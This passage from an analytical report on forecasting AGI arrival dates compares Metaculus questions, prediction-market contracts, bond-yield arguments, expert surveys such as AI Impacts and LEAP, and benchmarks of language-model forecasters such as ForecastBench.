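According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four weak tests as met in February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd challenge and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. This count is too generous because the question requires one system to do everything. GPT-3 also fell short of 90% on the Winograd challenge, scoring just under that on the original set and about 78% on a harder version, according to OpenAI's paper on the model. The GPT-4.5 result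 came from five-minute conversations, in which participants took the model for the human 73% of the time.

The question had not resolved by 26 October 2026, though its lower quartile, 23 September 2026, had passed. Either many forecasters had left old forecasts in place, or they expected a later ruling that an existing system had qualified.

The main obstacle is now probably the lack of a test, not a lack of ability. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and 62.7% with the standard set-up. In this benchmark, an agent has to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal. A model that can do this could plausibly learn an Atari game. However, the Loebner Prize has not been held since 2019, and AI companies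 train their models to say they are AI, which makes it hard for them to pass as human.

Another Metaculus question supports this reading. In October 2026, its forecasters expected superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the weak median gives January 2030, ten months before the median for "general AI" on the same day. This estimate is rough because medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. Taken at face value, these forecasts imply that superintelligence will arrive before any system meets the general question's criteria, which include passing a conversation test and building a model car. The general question's date is therefore probably too late for anyone pooling forecasts of AGI as a capability.

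### Contracts on Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Manifold's main AGI markets resolve based on a test of ability, while the Kalshi and Polymarket contracts resolve based on what a company announces.

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year when a system can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. A smaller Manifold market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, copies the criteria of the Metaculus question. Kalshi's contracts are also available through Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. The contract in Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. The one in *When will any company achieve AGI?* covers any company, but the company must state explicitly that it has achieved AGI, and claims of "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" don't count.

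| Contract | Pays out on | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI When?* (Manifold) | A high-quality Turing test | Mean of 2046, May 2026 |
| Copy of the Metaculus question (Manifold) | The four general AI tests | Mean of 2036, April 2026 |
| OpenAI achieves AGI (Kalshi, via Solflare) | OpenAI's announcement | 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028, 44% before 2030, April 2026 |
| Any company achieves AGI (Kalshi, via Solflare) | Any company's explicit announcement | 64% before 2029, 71% before 2030, 73% before 2031, June 2026 |

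In June 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance of an AGI announcement before 2029 at 64%, while Metaculus forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance by March 2029. These numbers don't conflict, because a company can announce AGI without its system passing any test. Pooling the Kalshi price as if it were a forecast of capability would make the combined forecast much too early.

Prediction markets give similar estimates for similar events. In late 2025, The Information's *When Will We Reach AGI* found that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI during the following year. In March 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a similar event at about 12%. Most of the variation in probabilities across AGI contracts therefore comes from differences in the events that trigger a payout.

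Events in September 2026 showed how much an announcement contract depends on wording. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Huang was not saying that Nvidia had built AGI, and Brockman presented his remark as a personal view. Neither statement clearly meets Kalshi's rule, but a slightly firmer one from Brockman might have met it, even though the model's abilities would have been the same.

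The amounts at stake are small. Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI during 2025 drew $358,000 in trades from about 1,000 traders, according to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket transactions. Its Yes price ended at around a tenth of a cent. By comparison, The Information reported nearly $10 million in bets on OpenAI's latest model in a single week. *AGI When?* has about 1,100 traders and Ṁ1.1 million in trades. The copy of the Metaculus question has 23 traders and Ṁ12,000 in trades, too little activity for its price to add much to the Metaculus forecast.

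Some of the best-informed people are also not allowed to trade. Kalshi's rules bar anyone with material non-public information from trading on the any-company contract, and The Information reports that AI companies are trying to stop employees from betting on confidential information. These restrictions are fair to other traders, but they weaken a common argument for markets, that prices reveal what insiders know.

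### Why "AGI When?" moved by ten years

The headline forecast on *AGI When?* was 2031 in April 2025, 2036 in March 2026 and 2046 in May 2026. Nothing in AI that spring would explain a ten-year delay, and the Metaculus median for general AI hardly changed between October 2025 and June 2026. The most likely explanation is how the market works.

The headline year is a mean, not a median. One trader explained that the site calculates it by multiplying each year by its probability and adding the results. When the headline year was 2031, another trader added up the probabilities for 2025 to 2029 and got 62%, so the median was 2029 or earlier. The last option, 2049, means "2049 or later", so it also includes the probability that no system ever passes the test or that the test is never held.

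A mean of this kind is very sensitive to the last option. Suppose that traders who expect an earlier resolution have an average date of 2031, and let q be the probability on 2049. The headline is then

2031 × (1 − q) + 2049 × q

A headline date of 2036 requires q = 28%, and 2046 requires q = 83%. The headline date could therefore move by ten years just because traders decided that the market was unlikely to resolve before its deadline, even if nobody changed their mind about when AI will be capable of passing.

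At least one trader had reached that view by March 2026 and sold their shares. They called the market "fundamentally flawed" because they read the rules as paying out only if someone organised the test and someone built a leading model that pretends to be human. Thin trading probably made the move larger. Two copies of the page from the same day in March show 2036 and 2038. The total amount traded, as rounded on the page, stayed at Ṁ1.1 million from March to May, so the ten-year move took less than Ṁ100,000 of play money.

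The Information wrote that Manifold traders thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2036. If that date was this market's headline, the description is wrong, because the headline is a mean and a mean doesn't split the probability in half. Dashboards make the same mistake when they average such headlines with Metaculus medians. It is better to use the market's probabilities for individual years and treat the probability on 2049 as leftover probability not assigned to any date.

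### Why prices on distant events are biased

Even a contract with perfect rules would give a distorted probability if it took years to pay out.

Interest lowers the present value of long-term contracts. If safe bonds pay 4% a year, a dollar in bonds grows to 1.04¹⁰ = $1.48 in ten years, so a certain payment of $1 in ten years is worth 1/1.48 = 68 cents today. For a contract that settles in ten years, someone who gives the event a 50% chance values Yes and No at 34 cents each. The two together cost $1, so this person buys neither.

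At a price of 50 cents, buying Yes beats bonds only for people who give the event at least a 74% chance, and buying No only for those who give it 26% or less, so everyone in between stays out. The effect is worse for unlikely events. Someone who is certain that the event won't happen will pay at most 68 cents for No, so they have no reason to push the Yes price below 32 cents. Discounting therefore makes unlikely distant events look more likely than they are, because nobody gains by correcting the price. The common claim that it makes distant events look less likely than they are is true only of likely events.

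Several factors weaken this result. Traders can sell before the contract ends if they expect the price to move. A Yes contract may pay as soon as the event happens, while a No contract pays only at the deadline. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, which removes most of the problem as long as its rate keeps up with bond yields. The bias is larger on exchanges that pay no interest and negligible for contracts that end within a few months.

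On many contracts, Kalshi has charged a trading fee of 7% of p(1 − p), where p is the price in dollars, or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. The fee is small compared with the interest a trader loses by holding a contract for ten years, but it is enough to make small pricing errors unprofitable to correct.

In June 2026, Kalshi's prices for an AGI announcement by any company implied that the chance of one would fall sharply between 2029 and 2030, assuming none had come earlier. Traders put the chance of no announcement before 2029 at 36%, including 7 points for an announcement in 2029 and 2 points for one in 2030. If none comes before 2029, the chance of one that year is 7/36, or 19%. If none comes before 2030, the chance for that year is 2/29, or 7%. There is no obvious reason for AI companies to become so much less likely to announce AGI in 2030. More likely, few people trade the later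 contract and its price is too low.

A Yes contract on AGI pays out only once AGI exists. By then, an extra dollar may be worth little because everyone is very rich, or a catastrophe may have left nobody to pay. Sempere gives the example of a question about whether we will get unimaginable wealth. Forecasters have an incentive to answer no, because the reward is worth less if the answer is yes.

The size of this effect depends on how much less the money is worth if AGI arrives. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance but thinks a dollar will be worth half as much to them if it arrives. They value Yes at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and No at 0.5, so they are indifferent between them when Yes costs 0.25/0.75 = 33 cents. Unlike lost interest, this effect always lowers the price of Yes. It affects Metaculus too, since points matter even less than money after a transformation, but Metaculus users give up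 no income by stating their real beliefs.

No single correction can remove all these biases, because the interest effect changes direction with the price. For a date many years away, the Metaculus curve is a better input than any of these contracts, despite its awkward tests. Contracts that settle within about a year are more useful, provided they are treated as forecasts of announcements.

### Timelines from real interest rates

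Bond markets are far larger than prediction markets and already price payments due decades from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that bond markets also contain a forecast of transformative AI. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect all available information. The three economists developed the argument in a later paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

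The argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in twenty years has less reason to save today, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less or borrow more, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, has to rise. In the simplest model,

r = ρ + γg + δ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, g = 2% and no extinction risk, the rate is 3%. If growth were certain to reach 30% a year, a common benchmark for transformative AI, the rate would be 31%. A great success and a catastrophe both raise the rate, so the method doesn't require a view on which is more likely. In support, Chow and colleagues show that countries with higher expected growth tend to have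 higher real rates.

Long-term real yields on US government bonds were below 2% when "AGI and the EMH" appeared in 2023. The essay concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years, so either short timelines were wrong or bonds were badly mispriced.

The formula assumes a known growth rate, and uncertainty makes the evidence weaker. Suppose there is a probability q that transformation comes during the life of a bond that pays out after T years. In the worst case for the bond, the payment is then worth nothing to its owner, either because the owner is so rich or because the owner is dead. This multiplies the bond's price by 1 − q and adds

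−ln(1 − q)/T

to its yearly yield. A 50% chance within ten years adds up to 6.9 percentage points to a ten-year yield. Nobody could overlook that, so bond prices in 2023 were good evidence that investors did not hold such a view. A 20% chance within thirty years adds at most 0.7 points to a thirty-year yield. Government deficits, central bank policy or demand for retirement savings can easily move yields by as much. The essay's case against a thirty-year horizon is therefore much weaker than its case against a ten-year one.

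Other objections concern the model itself. If AI makes a few owners of capital rich and lowers wages, workers who see this coming may save more, which pushes interest rates down. Greater uncertainty also encourages saving. And investors may not have thought about the question. An investor who disagrees with the market can bet on higher rates, but may wait many years to be proved right and would then be paid when money matters less, as with a Yes contract on AGI.

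In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) measured how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. The simple model implies that long-term yields should have risen if each release made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Instead, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-linked bonds and corporate bonds fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as a fall in expected consumption growth, or in the perceived chance of extreme outcomes such as extinction or an economy without scarcity.

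The finding is hard to turn into a date. Two years include only a few major releases, and other economic news also affects yields in the weeks after each one. Yields also react only to surprises, so a model that was a large advance could still lower investors' hopes if they had expected an even better one. The fall in yields counts against the claim that bond investors became steadily more convinced of imminent transformation over those two years, but it doesn't give a probability for any particular year. Interest rates can therefore serve as a rough check on a combined forecast of transformative AI, especially one that puts most of its probability within ten years, but they don't provide a distribution of arrival dates that could be included in that forecast.

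## Expert surveys and panels

Survey researchers can ask people directly for an arrival curve instead of inferring it from prices. The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run four times by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month in its newer, smaller LEAP panel.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites everyone it can reach who has published at certain leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and invited about 20,000 people. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Respondents received $50 each, and people who didn't answer got several reminders.

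Each respondent sees only some of the questions, chosen at random. Some are asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labor, which covers every occupation. Respondents give either the years by which the milestone becomes 10%, 50% and 90% likely, or the probability that it will happen within each of three fixed periods.

AI Impacts fits a gamma curve to each person's three points, but the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a shape and a scale, so it usually can't pass through all three exactly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 for full automation were 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. A gamma curve with a shape of 4 and a scale of 28 years comes close, with 11%, 48% and 93% at those dates. AI Impacts then averages the curves date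 by date, which is a linear pool with equal weights. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combines 1,714 answers for HLMI this way.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

(The 2016 date for full automation is the one listed in *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI...*, a small prediction market on a later round. For 2022, AI Impacts first reported an HLMI date of 2059 and later gave 2060.)

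The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, but this refers to the time remaining, which fell from 45 years to 37 mostly because six years had passed. Over the same period, the forecast date for full automation moved 26 years later. If researchers had learned something important about the pace of AI, both dates should have moved in the same direction, so much of the change in the full automation date is probably noise.

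In 2023 both dates moved earlier, by 13 and 48 years. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the two rounds, although recruiting from more venues may also have contributed.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in 2026. The full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought", so the researchers' expectations presumably moved earlier again. But the answers were well over a year old when published. Metaculus medians can move by years within a few months, so anyone who combines the survey with a current market price should treat it as a forecast made in December 2024.

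Respondents to the HLMI question also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The curve is therefore conditional on an assumption that the Metaculus question does not include. For someone who sees a 10% chance of a disruption that would postpone HLMI indefinitely, a 50% chance by 2047 under this assumption becomes an unconditional chance of 45%.

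### How much the wording matters

The answer format alone changes the forecast. In 2016, researchers who were asked when HLMI would be 50% likely gave a median of 40 years, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Because AI Impacts assigned the formats at random, the 20-point gap can't be attributed to differences between the two groups. Nobody knows which format better reflects what respondents believe, and AI Impacts averages the two.

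The choice between tasks and occupations has a far larger effect, with the two medians 69 years apart in the 2023 round. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job too. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but they point out that the questions also differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption about scientific activity, and the question on full automation follows several about specific occupations, which may remind people of jobs that look hard to automate.

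The gap is much smaller at the early end of the curves, where HLMI reaches a 10% probability in 2027 and full automation reaches it in 2037. The survey is therefore more informative about the chance of an early arrival than about the median, and it provides very little information about the upper tail.

Wording can matter even more for small probabilities. In a 2023 experiment published by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who believes in a tiny probability would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The reply is reasonable, and probabilities near the middle of an AGI forecast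 are much larger than these. Still, the experiment is a reason not to rely on a survey's estimate of the chance that AGI will arrive within a year or two.

The gap between tasks and occupations is the main difficulty in using a survey as one input to a combined forecast. The same round gives a median of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, and the data don't show which is better. Adamczewski merges the two questions because he considers them close enough in meaning. Averaging the two curves with equal weights gives a median of around 2080, if straight lines join the published points. When the target is automation of all work, that is a better input than either date alone because it includes the uncertainty about what respondents meant.

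The survey should not be given a large weight just because 2,778 people took part. More respondents reduce the sampling error, which is already small, but not the effect of the questions' wording. Changes between rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical and a constant distortion would largely cancel out.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

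LEAP began in June 2025 and was due to run for three years. The Forecasting Research Institute chose LEAP's experts by field and standing, unlike AI Impacts, which invites everyone who meets a publication rule. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's launch post, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. LEAP also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

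"Expert" therefore means different things in the two projects. Policy specialists are the largest group on LEAP, and computer scientists make up less than a quarter of its experts. Panelists forecast quantities and probabilities, and many also explain their answers. The first three waves produced 1.7 million words of explanation.

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

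- In every primarily non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same post gives another definition, the first year in which a commercial system does better than the best person at nearly all non-physical work. This standard of performance is higher, since the comparison is with the best person rather than the 90th percentile, but the definition has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation. The definition in the main text is more detailed and safer to use.

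The dates below assume, as before, that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

| | Chance before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (median) | 80% | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80% | | 2047 | |

Without that assumption, the superforecasters' forecast amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2047, and the experts' median falls in the late 2050s.

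LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI in two ways, because it leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost more than a person. But its overall median is about ten years later than the 2047 date from the 2023 survey. It is later because LEAP counts the possibility that AGI never arrives, which a gamma curve can't do, and because it requires a commercial product and the agreement of a majority. LEAP also surveys many people from outside AI research, which pushes the median later too. The comparison therefore doesn't show that experts became more sceptical between 2023 and 2026.

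The panel also forecast a benchmark from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. For the end of 2026, all three groups forecast between three and four hours, and a model passed three hours before the survey closed.

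Superforecasters predicted earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks. In LEAP's first three waves, however, superforecasters expected significantly less progress than experts on 26% of the relevant forecasts and more on only 4%, with no clear difference on the rest.

### What changed since 2025

Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave, held in mid-2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. The question uses statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, and level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

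The institute compared the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters. The average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

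This revision concerns impact and is not a change in the panel's AGI date. It does provide a forecast of transformative AI, because *Introducing LEAP* gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9. In Wave 8, experts on average gave a 24% chance to level 9 by 2040 and 11% to level 10, for a combined 35% chance of transformative AI, up from 32% in the first wave.

The 35% is hard to reconcile with the AGI forecast, which implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may arise because one figure is an average and the other comes from medians. Panelists may also believe that AI could transform society without matching strong professionals in every office job. If so, the usual assumption that impact follows capability by some years doesn't hold for these two definitions, and shifting one curve by a fixed delay would not give the other.

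### Questions that the panel itself settles

The AGI question will be resolved by what panelists say in the future, rather than by an exam or benchmark. This approach, called intersubjective resolution, avoids a problem with the Metaculus questions, where a capable system may exist for years without anyone arranging the required tests. It also lets the organisers reward accuracy on questions that have no official data.

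The drawback is that panelists have to forecast opinions as well as technology. Someone who expects a system to meet the definition in 2040 might answer 2045 because they think their colleagues will be slow to admit it. A panel planned for three years may also no longer exist in 2050. If it doesn't, it can't settle the forecasts, and the question is useful mainly for making people think about a shared standard.

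A first-wave question caused more serious confusion. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and its launch post originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

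A predicted share of votes is not the probability that a scenario will happen. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone on the panel will recognise it if it happens. A second panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Both expect an average vote of 23% for the rapid scenario, so they could give the same answer even though the second sees no chance of that scenario being right. The first panelist might also report the most likely vote share, which is 0%, instead of the average.

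*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* made this objection in November 2025, using the analogy that a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote doesn't have a 55% chance of winning. One of the white paper's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, citing earlier research on intersubjective questions. After further exchanges, in which the blogger titotal played a large part, the institute changed the wording but not the data. By 2 December 2025, both documents stated that the average expert thought 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario. Copies of the launch post with the old wording are still online, so someone combining forecasts could easily treat the 23% as a probability.

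The essay also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option and might bias answers toward faster progress. That scenario included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, as well as household robots that can make coffee. The white paper's author replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The programming part no longer looks ambitious, but the objection to the method is still fair. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require a second version of the question with a less ambitious lowest option.

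None of this invalidates the AGI forecast from Wave 8, because panelists gave the probability that a majority would agree, which is a definite event.

### Who answers, and what they know

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted didn't take part in its survey, and their views could have changed the result considerably. If respondents give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and the others would have given it 40% on average, the figure for everyone contacted is 0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 40% = 41.5%. Contacting more researchers wouldn't fix this if the same share responded.

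A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry much about AI were less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts replied that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of those who answered a first question reached the end. It also pointed out that researchers who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance as everyone else, 5%, of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. This is good evidence that safety advocates did not produce the survey's results on risk, but only indirect evidence about dates.

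The most relevant check on whether nonresponse skewed the forecast dates compares groups with different response rates. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and they expected HLMI earlier. If all of them had responded, the overall forecast would have been slightly earlier. Sarma and colleagues warn of a bias in the other direction, since people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what AI can achieve. AI Impacts can't correct for that bias by getting more AI researchers to respond.

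The choice of experts may also matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. LEAP, by contrast, found little difference between its groups of experts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance alone.

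The two findings are compatible. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panelists worked at one of five leading AI companies, so a view common inside those companies might not show up in the group's median. The 25 people interviewed are too few to measure the size of the divide. A survey of published authors may also miss some researchers at these companies, because they don't publish everything they work on.

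Knowing about AI also doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting when AGI will arrive. An expert on training methods may know little about how quickly companies can build data centers, and the AGI questions require judging both. Experts also disagree so widely that most of them must be far off, as AI Impacts itself says, although their average could still be accurate. Todd found that experts underestimated progress on recent milestones, though by less than superforecasters did.

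Surveys have some advantages over markets. AI Impacts knows whom it invited and can check who is missing, while the people behind a Metaculus forecast or a market price change from week to week. LEAP also returns to the same people, so the institute can tell whether a forecast changed because they changed their minds or because different people answered. Its respondents don't have to tie up money for decades or consider what a dollar will be worth after AGI.

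If one panelist forecasts 2035 and another 2070, their written explanations can show whether they disagree about technology or about what counts as AGI. A prediction market price doesn't provide this information. Someone combining forecasts could also use the explanations to remove answers about the wrong event, or to see how many panelists simply relied on Metaculus, which would then be counted twice.

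LEAP's expert survey is currently the best survey input for forecasting a capability date. Its definition is explicit and close to the usual meaning of AGI, its answers date from 2026, and its experts give the probability that AGI won't arrive this century. The 2023 AI Impacts curves are more useful for checking how much a question's wording can change the result. Giving each survey full weight alongside a market would overstate the evidence, because both groups of experts draw on much the same public information about AI.

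## Tests of language models as forecasters

LEAP's panelists answer one set of questions a month, while a language model can answer thousands of questions. Many of these resolve within weeks, so researchers have far more evidence about the model's accuracy on short-range questions. By late 2026, the best systems were forecasting events a few months ahead about as well as top human forecasters, but it is much less clear whether they can judge when AGI will arrive.

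### How an LLM forecaster works

An LLM forecaster is usually a program that calls one or more language models many times for each question. One of the best documented comes from a lab at the investment firm Bridgewater. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports how much most of the program's steps contribute.

Some systems first split the question into smaller ones, then search for news. For example, to forecast whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by March, a system might separately consider whether the company has hired banks and how long such filings usually take. In the AIA Forecaster, the model reads each set of results before choosing the next query, which worked better than using three queries fixed in advance.

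The model also needs a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. Metaculus gives the bots it runs for comparison a short prompt to state the time remaining, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, before giving a probability.

Two runs of the same model can find different articles and reach different answers, so the AIA Forecaster makes ten independent runs. A supervising model then looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. Its answer replaces the average of the ten forecasts only when it reports high confidence. A supervisor that read the ten forecasts without running further searches did worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers.

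The last step is Platt scaling, a form of recalibration:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b

Here p is the original probability, p′ is the corrected one, and a and b are numbers the analyst usually fits to past forecasts and outcomes. With b = 0, this is the extremizing formula with exponent a. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge toward 50%, probably because of how companies train them on human feedback. To correct for this, they use b = 0 and a = √3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81% and 40% into 33%.

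The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from an early round of ForecastBench, a benchmark described below.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Without search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor added | 0.1125 |
| With Platt scaling added | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

Platt scaling moves the forecasts from slightly less accurate than the superforecasters' to slightly more accurate. It helps less when its parameters are fitted to a different set of questions, as they would have to be for AGI dates. Fitting them to the same benchmark gave a score of 0.1071, while fitting them to different questions gave a worse score of 0.1104.

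Search matters even more on live markets. On 64 markets still open when the system made its forecasts, it scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without, which is worse than answering 50% every time. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models using only the wording of resolved Polymarket questions. On the later questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always stating the overall share of Yes outcomes. These models are older than today's best, but newer versions in the test were no better than the ones they replaced.

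### ForecastBench and the parity claim

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which entrants submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance and the economic database FRED. The other half are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

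Entrants answer different questions in different months, so the institute adjusts their scores for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, a market question's difficulty is the market's Brier score on the day forecasts are due, and the institute subtracts this from the entrant's score. If the market gives 60%, an entrant gives 70% and the event happens, the entrant's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07.

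The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 57 of their market questions have resolved. Their Brier score on these was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, for an adjusted score of −0.0173. The leaderboard adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and converts the resulting 0.0596 to an index:

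100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6

A forecaster who always says 50% scores about 50 on this index, and a perfect one scores 100.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for the hypothesis that it was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove equality, since a small sample can hide a real difference. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, where it led by 76.6 to 75.6 in August.

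The institute cautions that its comparison extrapolates from 2024 forecasts and becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. It also considers the overlapping error ranges better evidence of parity than of AI superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although research has found that teams do better. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions.

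The other main objection in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* is that models may copy market prices. ForecastBench includes a recent price with each market question, and the article cites the institute's own finding that GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with those prices. This is a problem for much of the leaderboard, but it doesn't explain the top result. According to Dominus, submitting the given prices unchanged would have scored about 70.9, well below both Cassi and the superforecasters. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and some referred to them in their explanations.

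The objection about teamwork is stronger, because the benchmark compares elaborate AI systems with people who had little chance to work together. The human sample is also small. The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally, so the 57 market questions together count as much as the superforecasters' 521 resolved dataset questions.

Scores from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters made no new forecasts between April and August, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the average market question in the pool had become harder. The institute has announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

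### FutureEval, season by season

In FutureEval, a tournament series run by Metaculus, professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at the same time, so the bots aren't compared with an old baseline. The professionals can also see and discuss each other's forecasts, which makes them closer to the kind of team Good Judgment recommends.

In the spring 2026 season, ten professionals and the bots were scored on the same 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals had three days for each question. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten bots that had scored best on a separate set of questions and combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions and a linear pool for numerical ones. It combined the professionals' forecasts the same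 way.

For an event that happens, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bot team's probability and h is the probability given by the team of human professionals. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
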